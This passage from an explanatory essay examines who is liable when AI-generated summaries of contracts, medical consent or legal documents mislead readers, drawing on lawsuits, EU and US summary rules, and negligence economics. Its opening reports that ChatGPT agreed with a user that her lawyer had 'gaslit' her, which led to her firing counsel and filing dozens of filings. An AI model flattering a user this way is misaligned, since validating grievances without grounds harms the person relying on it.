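A pending case in Illinois may clarify developers' liability. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes how Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in 2024 and signed a release. Her lawyer later explained that the release prevented her from reopening the case. She allegedly showed their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it agreed that she had. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings.

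The insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, as *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT helps people who can't afford a lawyer, and that it can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a settlement. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. The insurer may have chosen the wrong licensing law. It sued under one written for unlicensed individuals, but Illinois has another that bans corporations from providing legal services.

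A ruling against OpenAI wouldn't necessarily help people who rely on bad summaries, because they would still have to prove that the answer caused them a loss. It might also lead developers to make chatbots refuse questions about contracts, which would hurt people who can't pay a lawyer. A narrower bill in New York would ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Existing law already applies to some of these cases. In 2025, the FTC finalized an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 because it hadn't tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

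### Professionals who pass the summary on

A lawyer who forwards an AI summary without checking it can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The client would still have to prove that a competent lawyer would have caught the error and that it caused a loss. The client can sue over a purely financial loss because lawyers owe their clients a duty to protect them from it. The lawyer's main defense is that the client would have signed anyway.

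Clinicians likewise keep the duty to inform patients when software writes the summary, because the duty comes from treating the patient. A surgeon also knows things that the software may not, such as the patient's other illnesses and particular worries. If an AI summary omits a risk of paralysis and the patient is paralyzed, the patient can sue the surgeon or hospital without proving that the software was defective. The patient must prove that the risk was material, that nobody adequately explained it, and that a proper warning would have changed their decision.

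The surgeon's best defense is to have explained the risk in person, ideally with a record of the conversation. Blaming the software is a weak excuse for omitting a serious risk that any surgeon should know. It is more reasonable when the error is in a translation the surgeon can't read, although the hospital may then be at fault for using an unchecked translation. A hospital that has to compensate a patient could try to recover the money from the software supplier, but the usual limit on damages would apply. If the hospital pays $30,000 a year for the software and owes the patient $1 million, it could recover only $30,000.

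In medical research, US regulations make investigators responsible for obtaining consent, and an ethics board usually has to approve the consent materials before participants see them. An investigator who hands out an AI summary without the board's review may break the rules even if the summary is accurate. The regulations also ban consent language that appears to release researchers from liability for negligence, so researchers can't protect themselves with the kind of disclaimer that chatbot companies use.

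Approval doesn't make the board responsible for what participants are told. Reviewing a chatbot is harder than reviewing a form because the chatbot's answers change. The board could review the chatbot's instructions, source documents and answers to test questions. It could also require researchers to keep transcripts and report any change of model. The board has no control over chatbots that participants use on their own, but investigators can ask participants what they have understood and correct any mistakes.

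### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

If nobody else is liable, the reader bears the loss. Even when a claim succeeds, many courts can reduce the damages if the business proves that the reader was careless too. Economists often ask instead who could have prevented the error at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that liability should usually fall on that party.

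A US judge, Learned Hand, had already expressed a similar idea in 1947 as a test for negligence. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose 1,000 people a year join the gym after reading the same summary, and there is a 5% chance that the summary is wrong about the fee. If it is wrong, 200 of them leave early and pay an unexpected $200 each, or $40,000 in total. The expected loss is 5% of that, or $2,000. An employee could check the summary for $50, so the gym would be careless to skip the check.

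If every customer read the contract instead, at 20 minutes each and $15 an hour, the checking would cost $5,000, more than the loss it would prevent. It therefore makes sense for customers to rely on the gym. But without liability, the gym has little reason to spend even $50, because it receives the $40,000.

The tribunal in *Moffatt* seems to have reasoned similarly. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons think it saw Air Canada as better placed than a customer to ensure the chatbot was accurate. They expect harder cases when one company develops an AI tool and another uses it. For contract summaries, a developer can find errors that recur across thousands of contracts, while the sender of a contract can check the summary of that contract. But when people use their own chatbot, the sender never sees the summary. There is also good reason to leave some of the risk with readers, because only they know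 their own circumstances, such as that they may move away in six months.

The main objection is that liability would discourage helpful summaries. Suppose a platform makes every sensible check and its summaries still cause $2,000 of losses a year, but they save readers $10,000 by steering them away from bad contracts. The summaries are worth having, but if the platform earns only $500 from them and has to pay for every error, it will turn them off. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) raises a similar concern about the Munich ruling, that holding Google responsible for every generated answer could lead to overly restrictive moderation. The Munich court did not accept a stronger version of this argument, because Google hadn't shown that liability would make AI search impossible.

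A negligence rule largely answers the objection. The platform would pay only for errors that a worthwhile check would have prevented, so it could keep offering the summaries. Readers would bear the remaining losses, but on average they would still be better off than without the summaries.

Liability could also change what summaries contain. A false sentence is easier to prove in court than a harmful omission, so a business worried about lawsuits might write shorter summaries that are more faithful but cover fewer terms. To discourage omissions too, courts or lawmakers would need a standard for what a summary must include.

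## How does the law treat the official summaries it already requires?

Lawmakers have already written standards of this kind for several documents. In the EU, people get an official summary before they sign up for a phone or internet service, buy shares in a public offering, or put money into a packaged investment such as a fund. In the US, employers must summarize their pension plans, and researchers must begin a consent form with its key information. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest online platforms to summarize their terms.

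The laws that require these summaries differ greatly on who writes them, what they contain, whether they bind anyone, and who is liable if a summary conflicts with the full document.

| Summary | Who writes it | What it must contain | Does it bind? | Who is liable for a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU telecom contract summary | The provider, on an official template | Service, prices, length, renewal and termination | Yes, as part of the contract | The provider, under the contract |
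| EU prospectus summary | The company issuing or offering the securities | Key facts and specific risks | Not as a contract term | The people named in the prospectus |
| EU key information document | The company that creates the investment | Answers to fixed questions on risks, costs and early exit | Not as a contract term | That company, if an investor relied on the document and lost money |
| US pension plan summary | The plan's administrator | Eligibility, benefits and how people can lose them | No, but courts can order other remedies | The administrator or employer |
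| DSA summary of terms | The platform | Main terms, including users' remedies | The DSA doesn't specify | The platform, under general rules on compensation |
| Key information in US research | The researchers | Reasons to take part or refuse | It is part of a consent form, not a contract | The researchers, under the research rules |

### A summary that becomes part of the contract

The telecom rule is the strictest about holding a company to its summary. Article 102 of *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), known as the European Electronic Communications Code, requires providers to give consumers a free summary before a contract binds them. The summary must include the prices, the length of the contract, and the conditions for renewing or ending it. If a technical problem delays the summary, the contract takes effect only after the consumer has received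 the summary and confirmed their agreement.

Providers have to use an official template. Nkom, Norway's communications regulator, publishes a copy, *Contract Summary Template* (2020), with fixed headings such as "Price" and "Duration, renewal and termination". Its instructions require the provider's name at the top and forbid changes to three introductory sentences, including the statement that complete information is in other documents. But once the parties have a contract, the summary itself becomes "an integral part" of it, and, according to EUbusiness, the consumer doesn't have to sign the summary separately.

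Suppose a phone company's summary lists the contract length as 12 months, but the full terms list it as 24. Article 102 doesn't specify which prevails. But under EU law on unfair terms, courts resolve doubts about the meaning of a standard term in the consumer's favor, so the customer could probably leave after 12 months. Unlike in a misrepresentation case, they wouldn't have to prove that the summary persuaded them to sign.

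Omissions are harder to resolve than contradictions. If the summary correctly gives the length as 24 months but leaves out a €200 charge for leaving early, the two documents don't contradict each other. The company has broken the rule that a summary must include the conditions for ending the contract, but Article 102 doesn't cancel the charge. The gym's "Cancel any time" would raise the same problem, because a court could read that line and the $200 fee as parts of one contract.

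### Investment summaries and damages

A prospectus is the document a company publishes when it offers shares or bonds to the public, and it can run to hundreds of pages. The current EU rules, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), require a prospectus to name the people responsible for it. Those people must declare that, to the best of their knowledge, it is accurate and "makes no omission likely to affect its import".

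The rules protect companies from civil liability based solely on the summary, with two exceptions. A company can be liable if its summary, when read together with the rest of the prospectus, is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or doesn't provide key information. The second exception covers omissions, which Article 102 handles poorly. But because the summary is read together with the rest of the prospectus, a company that left a major lawsuit out of its summary could argue that an investor who read the whole document would have known about it. If courts accepted this, investors who relied mainly on the summary would be the least protected.

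National law determines what an investor has to prove and how much they can recover. Better Finance, a European investors' group, complains that without common rules on fault, causation and damages, similar cases end differently in different countries. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2025), has compared the national systems as part of assessing whether the EU should harmonize them further.

The rules for packaged investments are clearer. Under a 2014 regulation, the company that creates the product must write a key information document of no more than three pages, which answers a fixed set of questions. One is "How long should I hold it and can I take money out early?", so omitting an exit charge would leave a visible gap. An investor who relied on the document and lost money can claim damages if it was misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the binding contract. The company can't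 use a contract clause to avoid this liability, whereas Docusign relies on disclaimers for its AI summaries.

Answers to fixed questions can still be misleading. When these documents first appeared in 2018, the official method projected future returns from the previous five years, when markets had mostly risen, so even some of the "unfavourable" scenarios looked good. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned that investors could be misled, and the EU later changed the method. If a regulator designed a bad template for AI summaries, every summary that followed it would have the same flaw.

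### Amara: a summary that wasn't the plan

US pension law has unusually good rules on what a summary must contain. The summary must explain how people can lose benefits, and an average plan member must be able to understand it. Labor Department regulations also forbid exaggerating the benefits or minimizing the limitations. A summary of an apartment lease that praised the gym at length but covered the exit fee in five words would fail that test, even if every sentence were true.

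*CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011) is the leading case on what happens when a legally required summary misleads. In 1998, the insurance company CIGNA replaced a pension based on salary and length of service with an account that grew through company contributions and interest. According to Kaufman & Canoles' *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), some employees ended up with smaller benefits, and CIGNA's summary didn't adequately describe the features that caused this. For example, the opening balances didn't account for the old plan's generous early-retirement terms.

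The Supreme Court rejected the employees' argument that the summary's promises were part of the plan. The pension statute, ERISA, lets people claim benefits due under the terms of their plan, and the Court held that summaries provide information about the plan but "do not themselves constitute the terms of the plan". Justice Breyer's opinion also gave a practical reason. If summaries were binding, administrators might abandon plain language and write them the way lawyers write contracts.

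The headline of ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court* (2011) was premature. The Court suggested that another section of ERISA allowed equitable remedies, which are orders based on fairness rather than the literal terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Retirement Plans* (2011) explains that a court might rewrite the plan, hold a company to what it had led people to believe, or make it pay for losses caused by a breach of its duties. The Court didn't need these remarks to decide the case, so they weren't binding on lower courts. Even so, the trial court then ordered CIGNA to pay benefits under a rewritten plan, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2014.

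Riker Danzig's *CIGNA v. Amara and ERISA Claims for Faulty Summary Plan Descriptions* notes that employees seeking money would generally have to prove actual harm, but in some cases might not have to show that they relied on the summary. The Court pointed out that someone who never opened the summary might have counted on coworkers to warn them if the changes were bad. A misleading summary can therefore hurt people who didn't read it, because it keeps those who did from warning them.

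This flexible approach lets a judge ignore a trivial error and correct a serious one, but it can be slow. The employees sued in 2001 and waited 13 years for the appeals court's decision. That might be worth it for a pension, but few people would wait that long to dispute a $200 gym fee.

### Research and online platforms

Since 2019, the Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, has required consent to begin with a concise summary of the key information most likely to help a person understand why they might or might not want to take part. The rule has no fixed list of key information. The agencies that issued it suggested covering the study's purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, but left the choice to researchers and the ethics boards that review their consent forms.

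Asking for reasons to refuse is a better instruction than "summarize this". A daycare summary following it would have to mention the waiver, since few other terms are as likely to put a parent off. But the author decides which reasons matter, and usually wants people to join.

In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drug and device trials, proposed adding a similar requirement to its own regulations. In March 2024, the FDA and the federal office for research protections published draft guidance on key information. Even final FDA guidance is only advice, so researchers would be free to meet the requirement in another way.

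Article 14(5) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide a concise summary of their terms in clear language. The summary must include users' remedies, but the article doesn't specify what else it must cover. A platform could perhaps comply without mentioning that it can close an account for no reason. If a platform breaks the rule, users who suffer a loss as a result can seek compensation, and the European Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

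The summary must also be machine-readable, which should make it easy for a chatbot to use. But a chatbot that relied on it instead of the full terms would leave out everything the summary omits.

### Proposals for new summaries

In 2022, members of the US Congress introduced the Terms-of-service Labeling, Design, and Readability Act, or TLDR Act. It would have required many commercial websites to put a short summary at the top of their terms. The summary would have covered the sensitive data a site collects, the legal rights users give up, recent data breaches, and how long the full terms take to read. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

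The EU has considered a general duty to summarize terms, too. *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the doubts in the European Commission's review of consumer law: the duty would burden businesses, the key terms in a long document are hard to identify, and oversimplified terms could leave consumers less certain of their rights. Freshfields adds that it is odd to address too much text by adding more. That would be a good objection if people had to read both the full terms and a summary, but most people currently read neither.

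On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists its main provisions, which don't include a general duty to summarize terms. The closest provision is Article 26, which covers AI agents that can make contracts for consumers. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Scannell and Casey, 2026) explains that consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. The agent would have to show them key information before they confirmed a contract.

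The agent's supplier would also have to disclose any payment it receives for proposing a contract, and get the consumer's confirmation even if they had chosen full autonomy. The supplier of an agent funded by commissions would therefore have to ask for confirmation repeatedly. Article 26 covers software that can take actions with legal effects, so it doesn't seem to apply to a tool that only summarizes a lease and leaves the tenant to sign it. It also excludes financial services.

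The Act is still a proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force.

### What could carry over to AI summaries?

A fixed list of required contents is the most useful feature to copy, because a missing item is easy to notice. The list would have to vary by type of contract. Each version should end with a broader item modeled on the pension rules, such as "other ways you could lose money or rights", to cover unusual clauses.

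The prospectus rules also require companies to assess each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and to list the most material risks first in each category. Companies can't include generic risks or ones that serve only as disclaimers. An AI summary that ended with "Other terms and conditions may apply" would break such a rule.

Naming an author matters more for AI summaries than for older ones, because several companies can contribute to the text. A signer may see the gym's logo, the signing platform's interface and a notice that AI wrote the summary, without learning which company is responsible for it. The law could require the summary to name one responsible company. If the gym chose to show the summary, that company should probably be the gym, since it can easily check the text. The gym could then try to recover its losses from the platform.

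The telecom rules require providers to give customers information on a "durable medium", such as a file or an email, that they can keep and later reproduce unchanged. Preserving a copy of an AI summary would cost almost nothing, since 250 words take up less than two kilobytes and a million such summaries would fit on a cheap memory stick. The platform should also store any follow-up questions and the version of the contract that was summarized. Without these records, a customer who remembers reading "Cancel any time" may have no way to prove it.

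### Would binding summaries become vague?

Breyer's worry about binding summaries applies to AI as well, though the Court cited no study to support it. If the gym in the earlier example had to honor "Cancel any time", it would lose $40,000 in exit fees. It could avoid that loss by paying $50 to check the summary. It could spend even less by instructing the summarizer to write "Cancellation terms apply. See section 9", which could never be wrong but wouldn't tell members what the terms are.

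*The Summary and Risk Factors*, a book chapter on the prospectus rules, describes the tension between making a summary accurate and keeping it short. Companies that issue securities already face a page limit and a cap of 15 risk factors, so they must leave things out and may worry about liability for whatever they choose.

Binding summaries would therefore work badly unless the law prescribed their contents. If it did, it could treat a vague answer as no answer. The gym's summary would have a line for the cost of leaving early, and the gym could collect no more than the amount on that line, such as $200. If the gym wrote "See section 9" or left the line blank, it could not collect the fee. This approach resembles the warning box that Ayres and Schwartz proposed. It would also fix the weakness in the telecom rule, under which a company can leave out a charge and perhaps still collect it.

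The rule would need an exception for obvious errors. A tenant whose summary gives the rent as $18 a month instead of $1,800 knows it's a mistake and shouldn't get the apartment for $18.

A business could also protect itself by making its terms sound harsher than they are. If a rule only stopped businesses from enforcing terms worse than their summaries, Netflix would lose nothing by using GPT-4's version of its clause, which wrongly ruled out all refunds. Netflix could even save money if subscribers believed the summary and didn't ask for refunds. The prospectus rules handle this better because they cover any inaccurate summary, whichever side the error favors. A similar rule for AI summaries would let subscribers recover refunds they had missed because of the summary.

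If voluntary summaries were binding, businesses might also stop offering them, which could leave many signers with nothing to read except the contract. A phone company can't stop, because the law requires a summary, but senders on Docusign can switch theirs off. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring summaries for a few important types of contract, such as leases and employment contracts, and making only those binding. For other contracts, a right to damages for a misleading summary would give businesses less reason to withdraw summaries than making them binding would.

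None of this would help someone who relied on their own chatbot.

### A different summary for every reader

Every official summary has a fixed text that someone can check before people rely on it. A regulator approves a prospectus, and an ethics board reviews a consent form. But a language model can write a new summary each time someone opens a contract, so there may be no single text to check.

Suppose a gym's 1,000 members each get their own summary, and 1% of the summaries are wrong about the fee. If a regulator reads 50 of them, there is about a 60% chance that it sees none of the ten bad ones. If everyone got the same summary, reading it once would be enough. Complaints about individual summaries would also be less informative, because an error may have affected only one member, while an error in a shared summary reaches everyone.

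Individual summaries also make it harder to compare offers. BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, describes easier comparison as a main purpose of the telecom summary. Two phone contracts might look different only because the summarizer stressed the price in one and the speed in the other.

Yet a summary that is the same for everyone can't account for a child's allergy or a tenant's plan to move in six months. One solution is to split the summary into a prescribed part and a personal part. The business would generate the prescribed part once for each version of the contract, have a person check it, and show everyone the same text. The summarizer could then add points for the individual reader and answer questions, and the platform would keep a record of what the summarizer wrote.

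The law would still have to deal with conflicts between the two parts. If the fixed part lists a $200 exit fee and the chatbot tells a member that leaving is free, the gym could argue that the member had already seen the right figure. Air Canada made a similar argument about the correct page on its website, and lost. Holding the gym to its chatbot's answer would be fairer to the member, who asked because they wanted to be sure. It would also give the gym a good reason to have the chatbot quote the fixed part word for word when asked about fees.
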